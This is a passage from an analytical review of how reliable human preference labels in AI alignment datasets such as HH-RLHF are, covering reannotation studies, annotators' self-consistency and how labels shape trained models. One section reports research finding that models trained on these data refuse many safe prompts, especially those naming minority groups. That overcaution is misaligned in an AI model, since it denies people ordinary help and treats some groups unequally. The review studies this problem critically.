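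### A repeat of 1,000 helpfulness comparisons

The largest human reannotation published so far appears to be a by-product of research on how annotators read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) hired 300 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and three of them judged each of 1,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The text was blurry except under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record which words each person read and for how long. They adapted Anthropic's instructions and showed the two responses in random order.

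The new annotators agreed with 59 percent of the original labels and reversed the other 41 percent. If that rate held for all roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, a second collection would reverse about 48,000 of them. De Langis and colleagues consider this level of agreement reasonable because Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the crowdworkers on only 63 percent of comparisons.

Their data are also a rare test of whether agreement within one group of annotators predicts how often a second group will reverse the labels. The new annotators' agreement with each other was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, which means that any two of them made the same choice about 62.5 percent of the time if the two options were equally common. If the old and new annotators were interchangeable, the reversal rate would be 37.5 percent. The actual rate was only three or four points higher, so most of the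 reversals would probably have occurred even between two annotators from the same group.

A 59 percent match corresponds to a cross-replication reliability (cross-kappa) of about 0.18. If Anthropic's workers were as consistent with each other as the new annotators were, the normalized value would be about 0.72. With 1,000 pairs, the match rate has a margin of error of up to three points, so the normalized value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. These figures assume that 59 percent is the match rate for individual annotators. If it is the rate for the majority vote of three, the gap between the old and new groups would probably be larger, because independent errors partly cancel out in a majority vote.

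The mouse data suggest that carelessness wasn't the main reason people disagreed. Pairs of annotators who disagreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who agreed (57 and 58 percent). They had also read more slowly and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, as one would expect if the disagreements were mostly close calls.

But people often stopped reading before the end of a response. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. This may matter little when they are comparing how useful two cooking tips are. It could matter more when they are judging harmlessness, because a single dangerous sentence at the end can decide the comparison.

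New labels can be odd, too. In one example from the study, a user asks for interesting flavorings for beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other states that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator lingered on the weapon remark, then chose that response as more helpful. If the original label favored the marinade, the new label reverses it but probably doesn't correct an error.

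### Letting annotators reject both responses

When annotators must pick one of two responses, their label doesn't show whether they thought either was any good. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, therefore added two options, "both are good" and "both are bad". Three members of their lab, all familiar with HH-RLHF, relabeled 80 harmlessness pairs and 80 helpfulness pairs and noted their reasons. Like Anthropic's workers, they decided for themselves what "better" meant.

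By majority vote, the three annotators preferred the rejected response in 25 percent of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25 percent. They gave three different answers in fewer than 5 percent. "Chosen is better" and "both are good" therefore make up at most half of the pairs combined. Among the pairs where the majority preferred one response, it disagreed with the original label at least a third of the time.

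Extra options such as "neither" explain much of the difference between the 25 percent and the 41 percent from de Langis and colleagues. If the lab members had been forced to choose in the pairs they called bad, and had split evenly between the old label and its opposite, the reversal rate would have risen by 12.5 points to at least 37 percent.

The three annotators agreed with each other more than the Prolific workers did, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.46. But they were colleagues from one lab, so they probably shared assumptions about what a good AI response looks like, and people with other assumptions might agree with them less. The form also named its options "chosen is better" and "rejected is better". If the annotators saw those names while they worked, they knew the original label, and the relabeling was not fully independent.

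### Six reasons for unreliable labels

Yeh and colleagues then reviewed the reversed pairs, the "both are bad" pairs and the low-agreement pairs. They gave each pair a code based on the annotators' notes and grouped the codes into six sources of unreliability.

The simplest problem is mislabeling. In one conversation about date ideas, the user likes the idea of board games and asks for other recommendations. The chosen response praises board games but recommends nothing, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

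Three other sources are forms of label variation:

- Some questions are subjective or lack context. For a visitor to San Diego, whether Legoland is a better suggestion than shopping and craft beer depends on the visitor.
- Annotators use different criteria. When a user wants a program that reads books aloud, some people prefer an immediate suggestion and others prefer a question about the user's budget.
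- Annotators can share a criterion but apply different thresholds. One user asks for help with a fake online identity, and the chosen response explains how to change the details of a Google account. Some annotators found that harmless and preferred it to the alternative, while others thought both responses were harmful.

The remaining two sources are pairs in which both responses make harmful suggestions and pairs in which both contain misinformation or miss the point. The sources were distributed very differently between the pairs on which the annotators disagreed and those they agreed were bad:

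| Source of unreliability | Low agreement | "Both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeling | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 4% | 36% |

Variation accounts for 94 percent of the cases where the new annotators disagreed with each other, and mislabeling accounts for almost none. More careful annotators would therefore do little to stabilize these labels, although clearer instructions might.

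Yeh and colleagues argue that when both responses were harmful, the original workers had no justifiable basis for a choice and had to pick at random. That seems too strong, because Anthropic asked which response was *more* harmful, and two harmful responses can differ greatly in the damage they would do. In their own example, a user plans to rob a neighbor. The chosen response discusses when the neighbors are least likely to notice and advises against stealing electronics. The rejected one warns that it would be hard to stay quiet but says it's worth a try. These two are similar enough in harm that reannotation could easily reverse the label, but the label would be much more stable for a pair with one vague response and one detailed plan.

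### What the 64 percent figure covers

The first version of *How Reliable Is Human Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024) reports a mislabeling share of 64 percent, which is easy to misread without knowing how Yeh and colleagues divided the dataset. They had eight reward models score the pairs in HH-RLHF and sorted the pairs into four groups by how many models agreed with the recorded label. No model agreed with the label on 7.11 percent of pairs, and agreement was low on another 18.66 percent. The other two groups, with higher agreement, make up the remaining 74 percent.

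Yeh and colleagues attributed to mislabeling 64 percent of the pairs for which no reward model agreed with the recorded label and a majority of the three human annotators also preferred the rejected response. Pairs with no reward model agreement made up 7.11 percent of the dataset, so even if the annotators had reversed all of them, the pairs attributed to mislabeling at that rate would be less than 5 percent of the dataset.

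The figure also rests on few pairs. The annotators reversed about 40 of the 160 pairs, and some of those may fall outside the no-agreement group. The coding scheme also counted a reversed pair as a label error if the annotators left no notes on it, on the theory that obvious errors need no explanation. That may often be right, but people also leave notes blank when they are tired or have nothing to say, so the true share of label errors could be lower.

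### A reversal rate for the whole dataset

One could in principle get a better estimate for all of HH-RLHF by averaging the four groups' reversal rates, weighted by each group's share of the dataset. But the 2024 version shows the votes and kappa for each group only in a chart, and the 2025 version gives only the totals.

The weighting of the groups could greatly affect the overall figure of 25 percent. The 2025 version describes the 160 pairs as a random sample, but a random sample would contain only about 11 pairs from the no-agreement group, very few for comparing groups. If each group instead supplied 40 pairs, pairs with suspicious labels would be heavily overrepresented, and 25 percent would be too high for the dataset as a whole.

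How much too high depends on where the 40 or so reversals fell. If the annotators reversed all 40 pairs in the no-agreement group and no others, the rate for the dataset would be only 7 percent. If the reversals were spread evenly over the four groups, it would be 25 percent. With 20 reversals in the no-agreement group, 12 in the low-agreement group and 4 in each of the others, it would be

$$0.0711 \times \tfrac{20}{40} + 0.1866 \times \tfrac{12}{40} + 0.7423 \times \tfrac{4}{40} \approx 0.17$$

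If the sample was balanced in this way, a majority of these annotators would clearly prefer the rejected response in somewhere between 7 and 25 percent of HH-RLHF pairs. This assumes that reversals don't become more common as the reward models' agreement with the label rises. A forced choice would raise the rate, because it would also turn some "both are bad" votes into reversals.

### Training on the cleaned dataset

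Yeh and colleagues used the reward models to produce a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean, partly by removing pairs whose labels had low agreement from the models. They then trained a model on HH-Clean and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of a model trained on the original data. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied in 77 percent of comparisons.

A "win-tie rate" counts ties as successes, so it sounds more impressive than it is. Two equally good models that tie in 30 percent of comparisons would each have a win-tie rate of 65 percent. HH-Clean's rate still means that the model trained on the original data won only 23 percent of the time, so the cleaning very likely helped, as judged by GPT-4.

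It's less clear whether removing wrong labels caused the improvement, because filtering also removes close calls and pairs with two poor responses. GPT-4 may also favor the same qualities as the reward models that did the cleaning, such as length or good organization. Human judges would have made the comparison more informative, as would a third model trained on data with the same number of pairs removed at random.

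HH-Clean used human judgment only in the study of 160 pairs, and models did the rest of the work. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 relabel HH-RLHF to make their own cleaned version, and *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods of this kind. None of them measures how often people would reverse a label.

### Chosen responses that are still harmful

Chehbouni and colleagues read more of the harmlessness data than anyone else who has published on it, but they didn't compare responses. They first read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories. Then they took a random 10 percent of the harmlessness data, about 4,200 conversations that ended in the chosen response, and sorted them into three categories:

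- *Acceptable* (11.8 percent): the model refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice.
- *Unhelpful* (44.5 percent): the model causes no harm because it fails. It produces nonsense, misunderstands the user, repeats the question or asks for more information.
- *Harmful* (43.7 percent): the model does what the user wanted or expresses harmful opinions, for example about a minority group.

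A harmful response can be the correct choice when the alternative is worse, so we can't conclude that 43.7 percent of the labels are wrong, or 88 percent. Suppose a user wants revenge on a roommate, and one response suggests hiding the roommate's keys while the other suggests putting laxatives in their food. Both are harmful, but nearly everyone would find hiding the keys less harmful, so that label would probably stay the same however many times people repeated the annotation.

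Conversely, a label can be unstable even when both responses are acceptable. If both are polite refusals that differ by a few words, the preference between them is close to random. Readers therefore cannot draw any definite conclusion about the reversal rate from the three percentages.

Reversals might be common when both responses fail to make sense or when the user never asked for anything dangerous, because annotators then have little basis for choosing. Among the prompts that were supposed to be provocative, Chehbouni and colleagues found one asking what one would write with alphabet soup and another asking whether time flows only forward. A worker still had to mark one of the two answers to each as more harmful.

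The categories themselves might not survive reannotation. Chehbouni and colleagues labeled the conversations themselves, each only once, and they acknowledge that several perspectives would have been better. With 4,200 conversations, sampling error is only about 1.5 points, but two readers could disagree by much more. Some people would consider a request for more information a sensible reply to a suspicious question and would move those responses from "unhelpful" to "acceptable".

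### What models learned from the chosen responses

To test how these data affect models, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models without extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They used three versions of HH-RLHF: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered dataset without prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO.

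They tested the models on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. Some prompts are unsafe, and others are safe but resemble unsafe ones, for instance because they use the word "kill" in an innocent sense. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and a program counted answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
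|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

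The harmlessness data clearly affected the models. All three refused far more unsafe prompts after training on the full dataset, so labels that seem poor individually still carried a usable signal. But the models also refused many safe prompts, and some apparent refusals were just confusion. A program that searches for apologies counts "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking" as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the helpfulness data alone. Chehbouni and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the many chosen responses in which the original model did not know what to say.

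The training method probably makes this worse. DPO uses only the difference between the two responses, which is what the annotators judged. But the imitation step before it trains the model to copy every chosen response, including the harmful and confused ones, so the model can learn bad habits even when the labels are perfectly reliable.

Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. In a second test, the researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92 percent of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 percent of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30 percent of those with "young" and 20 percent of those with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness prompts, so a model may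 learn to associate them with danger. Training on the filtered data lowered the refusal rate for nearly all the terms.

However, filtering removed whole conversations, so some of the drop could reflect having less harmlessness data. After filtering, GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts, and Pythia refused slightly more safe XSTest prompts. No model in these experiments was trained on corrected labels. Relabeling might not have helped much with the identity terms, since it changes which response is chosen but not the prompts.

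### Disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Two newer collections of general preference data, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, have several judgments per pair, which the dataset makers had merged into one label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments and counted the pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those on which everyone had at most a slight preference. They found such disagreement on 39 percent of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2.

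These are not reversal rates either, because MultiPref has four annotators per pair and a single dissenter is enough to make a pair "diverging". Two annotators picked at random choose opposite responses half the time if the four split three to one, and two thirds of the time if they split evenly. The diverging pairs in MultiPref would therefore add about 20 to 26 percentage points to a reversal rate, or less where some annotators called a tie. Disagreements over slight preferences would add more.

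Zhang and colleagues also studied samples of the diverging pairs to learn why people disagreed, and like Yeh and colleagues, they found mostly variation. A disagreement could have several causes. Differences in taste over length, format or complexity, along with ambiguous prompts, influenced more than 75 percent of disagreements. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, played a part in 14 percent of the MultiPref sample and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample.

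In MultiPref, 16 percent of the sampled disagreements concerned safety, as when one response rejected the physical punishment of pets and the other described "acceptable" ways to do it. Another 20 percent concerned pairs in which both responses refused in some way. Neither kind of disagreement appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample. A reversal rate measured on general data may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in safety data, where refusals are much more common and annotators have to decide both whether a model should refuse and how.

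The public version of HelpSteer2 also omits about 2,000 of the 12,000 pairs because annotators disagreed too much about them, so relabeling it would probably reverse fewer preferences than relabeling the full collection.

### The missing study of harmlessness labels

Nobody appears to have published a large, independent human reannotation of the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF. The closest is the study by Yeh and colleagues, which included 80 harmlessness pairs. With so few pairs, a reversal rate of 25 percent would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. BeaverTails has several labels per answer, but they all come from the original collection. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change, but it extrapolated from labeling done by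 language models.

Other human studies used different material or had another purpose. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) relabeled 720 items to study the sources of disagreement. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they chose between responses to 360 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of general conversations. The study used the two most contrasting responses to each prompt, so even high agreement with the original labels would not carry over to ordinary pairs.

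Cost can't be the main obstacle to reannotation. De Langis and colleagues paid each participant $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or about $900 for 3,000 judgments, not counting the platform's fees. At that rate, four new labels on each of 1,000 harmlessness pairs would cost about $1,200. Those labels would be enough to estimate the reversal rate to within about three percentage points and would give some evidence on whether majority votes would stabilize the labels.

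Harmlessness labeling is probably harder to repeat than helpfulness labeling. De Langis and colleagues chose the helpfulness data because participants in a pilot study found its instructions more intuitive. New annotators for the harmlessness data would have to read slurs and instructions for crimes, then judge degrees of harm without a definition.

Yeh and colleagues suggest collecting preferences for a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, as researchers already do with shared test collections for search engines. Doing this for harmlessness preferences, with the responses also fixed, would show how many labels reverse between rounds and whether the reversals follow changes in what people consider harmful.

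## What happens when the same person labels twice

New annotators reversed 41 percent of the HH-RLHF helpfulness preferences that de Langis and colleagues showed them. Perhaps the old and new annotators wanted different things from a response, or perhaps each person's answers vary from day to day. Comparing the labels a person gives the same items on two occasions helps distinguish these explanations. If annotators always repeat their own labels, all the disagreement between them comes from differences in judgment. If they repeat their own labels no more often than two different annotators agree, the annotators may not differ in judgment.

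Nobody appears to have published a study in which the same people labeled preference pairs from a safety dataset twice. The closest evidence comes from people who labeled offensive posts twice and from people who rated similar prompts for harm.

### How a test-retest study works

Test-retest studies measure intra-annotator agreement, and the result depends on how long people wait before labeling the same items again. If the interval is too short, they remember their first answers and repeat them. Suppose annotators would repeat 74 percent of their labels if they judged every item afresh, but they remember their first answer on 40 percent of the items. The measured agreement will be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.74, or about 84 percent. Even without memory, someone who sees an item twice in one session is in much the same mood both times and has the same other items in mind. Repeats within a session therefore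 overstate how stable the labels would be a month later. If the interval is too long, people may change their opinions, so low agreement no longer means that they were unsure.

Researchers seldom test whether a person gives the same item the same label twice. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language technology and found only 56 that reported this measure, called intra-annotator agreement. More than half were about machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 did not give enough information to work out the time between labels, and most of the others seem to have collected both labels in the same session. Two papers compared several intervals, one from a week to a month and the other from minutes to days. In both, people became less consistent as the interval grew.

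### Four tasks, two weeks apart

For their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific and chose 50 items from each of four existing datasets. The annotators decided whether a post was offensive, whether a text was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to something. Two weeks later they labeled all the items again. Of the 30 people who began, 16 completed both rounds.

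| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats their own label |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

When the annotators labeled the same items a second time, they changed about a quarter of their labels. For offensive language, the task closest to safety data, they agreed with themselves only six points more often than they agreed with each other.

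To see what so small a gap implies, suppose that person $i$ calls a particular post offensive with probability $p_i$ each time they see it. The chance that someone repeats their own label then exceeds the chance that two people agree by

$$2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where the variance measures how much the probabilities differ from person to person. If half of the annotators always called the post offensive and the other half never did, the gap would be 50 points. A gap of six points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.17. For a post that people call offensive half of the time, individual probabilities would typically lie between 33 and 67 percent. On this reading, most annotators were wavering, and few belonged to a settled camp.

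Two people labeling the same post disagreed about its offensiveness 31.7 percent of the time, and one person labeling the same post twice contradicted their earlier label 25.6 percent of the time. So about four fifths of the disagreement between people would have arisen even if the same person had given both labels. The exact share is uncertain because the 25.6 percent figure comes from only 50 posts and has a margin of error of about four points.

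People may still have differed in their standards, despite the small gap. Kappa for offensive language was 0.05 between different people and 0.27 when the same person labeled twice. Both values are low, partly because the annotators seem to have given one of the two labels about four times out of five, so chance alone would have produced agreement of roughly two thirds. The values suggest that only a small part of each person's labeling was repeatable, and that most of this part was specific to that person. A second collection with new people would recover very little of that repeatable part.

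Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed, so labels for ordinary items would presumably be more stable. But that choice doesn't explain why the gap was so small. People could have held firm and opposite views about the disputed posts, in which case nearly everyone would have repeated their own label.

Dropout could have made the results look better, because people who return for a second round may well be more conscientious. If the 14 who dropped out had returned and repeated only 60 percent of their labels, the average for all 30 would have been about 68 percent.

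An earlier study of hate-speech labels by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) found almost the same stability, 74.5 percent, over a similar interval and with people from the same website. The result for offensive language is therefore unlikely to be specific to those 50 posts, although both studies used the same kind of paid online worker.

Careful annotators can be more consistent on ordinary material. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), five of the researchers labeled 100 randomly chosen social media posts as offensive, normal or undecided, then did it again at least a week later. Two gave each post a single label and repeated 91 percent of their labels on average. The other three gave each post three labels, under different definitions of offensiveness, and repeated 86 to 89 percent. The researchers had written the guidelines, which probably helped.

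Even under the strictest definition, by which any offensive word makes a post offensive, the three researchers' own inconsistency could account for more than half of their disagreement with each other. They were unanimous on 64 percent of posts, so two of them would have agreed on about 76 percent and disagreed on 24 percent. They contradicted themselves on 14 percent.

New annotators from the same pool can't be expected to match the old labels more often than the old annotators would match themselves, because the gap between the two rates depends on the variance between annotators, which cannot be negative. If HH-RLHF workers would have repeated 74 percent of their harmlessness labels, a second collection with one new label per pair would reverse at least 26 percent of the labels, even if everyone had the same idea of harm. Better recruitment could not remove those reversals, though clearer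 instructions might reduce them.

### Can repeats separate ambiguity from subjectivity?

Repeated labels might also show why an item causes disagreement. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a "reliability-stability matrix", which combines agreement between people (reliability) with agreement within them (stability):

| | Low agreement between people | High agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
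| High agreement within people | Subjective: people hold different but steady views | Straightforward |
| Low agreement within people | Ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled | Systematic errors, or values that changed between rounds |

Having the same people label safety data twice would be very useful. If harm labels are unstable because the pairs are ambiguous, dataset makers should write clearer instructions. If people hold steady but opposite views about harm, clearer instructions won't resolve the disagreement, and someone has to decide whose views should count.

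In the offensive-language task, 38 percent of posts fell into the matrix's straightforward corner, 30 percent into the ambiguous corner, 18 percent into the subjective corner and 14 percent into the corner for errors and changed values. To check the classification, two language researchers read the items from all four tasks and marked each as straightforward, ambiguous or subjective, then resolved their disagreements with the help of a third. Their marks had no significant relationship to the agreement figures (p = 0.26), and Abercrombie and colleagues report that the check failed to validate the matrix.

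The check was weak because the two researchers hardly agreed on which items were ambiguous and which were subjective. Before discussion, their kappa was 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for whether a phrase refers to something. The stability figures for single items are also imprecise. Each is based on 16 people, and chance alone would produce about half of the variance between the offensive-language posts, so many posts could easily have been misclassified.

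More annotators would make the measurements more precise, but the idea might still fail, because the matrix depends on people answering consistently when a question is a matter of values. Someone who cares about both free expression and the feelings of a minority group may call a joke offensive and then, two weeks later, call it acceptable. The matrix would class that joke as ambiguous, even though the person fully understood it both times.

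### Do annotators have preferences to repeat?

In *Position*, an argumentative paper for a machine-learning conference, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from this kind of instability that many of the labels used to train language models may not express preferences at all.

The argument depends on two older ideas. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many people had apparently answered without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often form a preference only when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. These constructed preferences mean something when people express them, but they may differ on another occasion.

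Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response probably reflect stable preferences. They are more concerned about judgments of harm, political neutrality and other contested values. They would exclude non-attitudes from training because these carry no information about what people value, but would keep constructed preferences and try to elicit them better.

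The evidence comes from two datasets that contain scores instead of choices between responses. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own messages, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them. Kirk and colleagues warn that a slider demands more thought than a simple choice and so adds some noise to each person's scores.

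The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains harm ratings of 150 prompts by 100 Americans. Each person rated every prompt once, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). A language model wrote 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, in steps from harmless to clearly harmful. Li and colleagues then selected the 150 prompts from these versions, choosing mostly borderline ones and no more than two versions of any request.

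PluriHarms has no true repeats and PRISM has only accidental ones, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats. They turned each text into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 for identical texts. Pairs had to have a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores for the two items differed by at least 15 points.

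By this measure, 19.9 percent of candidate pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7 percent in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent, but both rates have problems.

The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of the seven, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of these four, for instance, one prompt asks how a school records its students' grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about them. In about 106 cases across the four pairs, a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The researchers call those ratings consistent in their detailed analysis, but the 35.7 percent evidently includes them. Without them, the rate falls to about 20 percent.

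The PRISM rate depends on which pairs count as candidates. A robustness check with the same similarity cutoff covers 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9 percent of them are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the difference. A pool that large probably includes different responses to the same message, which people ought to score differently. The claim that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56.4 percent of similar pairs fits this larger pool much better than the smaller one, so it may be weak evidence of inconsistency.

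### The 44 identical repeats

Among the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 44 had exactly the same message, response and model. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello".

Ghafouri and colleagues read the 44 cases and classed 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer fair or evasive. Another four looked like mistakes. In one of them, a participant gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the user's message. The last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

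The researchers selected these cases for a difference of at least 15 points, so the cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves. The researchers do not report how many identical repeats received similar scores, and they acknowledge that their sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are. Most of the cases also have little to do with safety. Eighteen were pleasantries such as greetings and thanks, eight were factual questions, and only four involved contested values.

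The classification is partly circular because one criterion for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. The finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar messages were non-attitudes largely follows from that criterion. The researchers also concede that having no opinion and having a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

Some of the repeated ratings may not come from two separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side, and the model could easily have produced the same short greeting twice. When the repeats come from different conversations, the earlier messages may differ, which can justify different scores for the same words. For example, "You're welcome" deserves a better score after good advice than after bad advice.

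### Three pairs of equivalent prompts

The PluriHarms analysis is more relevant to safety. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven prompt pairs to be the same request in different words. People with a settled view should have rated both versions about equally, but 16.7 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one version and 0 in the other.

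The average conceals large differences between the three pairs:

| Subject | Average rating of each version | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2, 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2, 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6, 64.7 | 24.2% |

The Goldman Sachs questions are so harmless that nearly everyone rated them close to zero, which left little room for scores to differ and makes the overall rate look lower. The reactor pair may make it look higher. Its versions differ by 15 points on average, so the annotators as a group seem to have thought one request was worse. One version tells the user to ignore alarms and the other to suppress automatic shutdown, and a reasonable person might not consider these equally dangerous.

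The app pair is the best test because its two averages are almost equal and lie in the middle of the scale. About 20 of 90 people changed their rating by more than 30 points. That is a substantial share, but it comes from a single pair of prompts. The prompts also differ slightly, since one rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps.

A follow-up survey adds little. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded prompts, and two of them (about 13 percent) changed at least one rating by 15 points or more. But the average ratings of the two versions differed by 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few people making such large changes.

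### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's harm judgment for 18.6 percent of prompts. If that is right, a safety dataset's labels depend heavily on whether its makers screen for consistency.

This analysis uses neither repeated labels nor similar prompts. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated an inconsistency ratio:

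$$\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

A low ratio means that an annotator rates all the prompts on one theme similarly. The prompts on each theme range from mild to severe, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt about self-harm a 95. A low ratio could therefore be a sign of stable values or of a failure to distinguish mild prompts from severe ones.

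Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive.

The limits of the scale could produce such a correlation without any difference in consistency. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts on one theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five milder prompts on other subjects 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A strict annotator sees the same differences but adds 30 points to every rating. The scale ends at 100, so the strict annotator rates the theme's prompts 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The ratio of variance within the theme to overall variance is 0.38 for the lenient annotator and 0.17 for the strict one. The strict annotator looks about twice as consistent only because the scale caps the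 highest ratings. Dividing by each person's own variance does not correct for this, since the milder prompts stay below 100 and keep that variance high.

The 18.6 percent doesn't match the detailed results either. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. The majority judgment changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The two add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, which may be the source of the published figure. If so, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment for 11.3 percent of prompts.

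Removing annotators at random would also change the majority rating on some prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with random removal. As a rough estimate, if the share of annotators who rate a prompt above 50 is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across prompts, removing a random half of 100 annotators would change the majority on about 4 percent of prompts, or six of the 150. The number would be higher if annotators were almost evenly split on many prompts, as one would expect in a dataset of borderline cases. So perhaps a third or more of the 17 changes would have occurred with random removal too.

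Much of the remainder could come from leniency. The filter removed people who tended to give lower ratings, so some prompts near the dividing line were bound to become "harmful". To separate the effect of leniency from that of inconsistency, the researchers would have to remove a group of equally lenient annotators with low inconsistency ratios and see how many judgments changed. They say that nobody has yet tested whether such filtering improves a reward model.

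### Inattention and ordinary noise

Inattention is a simpler explanation for all these results. The PluriHarms annotators answered 60 survey questions and rated 150 prompts in a median of 65 minutes, so they can't have thought for long about each one. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and label clear-cut items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which carelessness alone would not explain.

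The reply is plausible but incomplete. The paper reports no separate figures for people who passed the checks, and someone can pass a check and lose concentration ten prompts later. Inattention also affects hard items more than easy ones, so it could produce inconsistency that varies with content.

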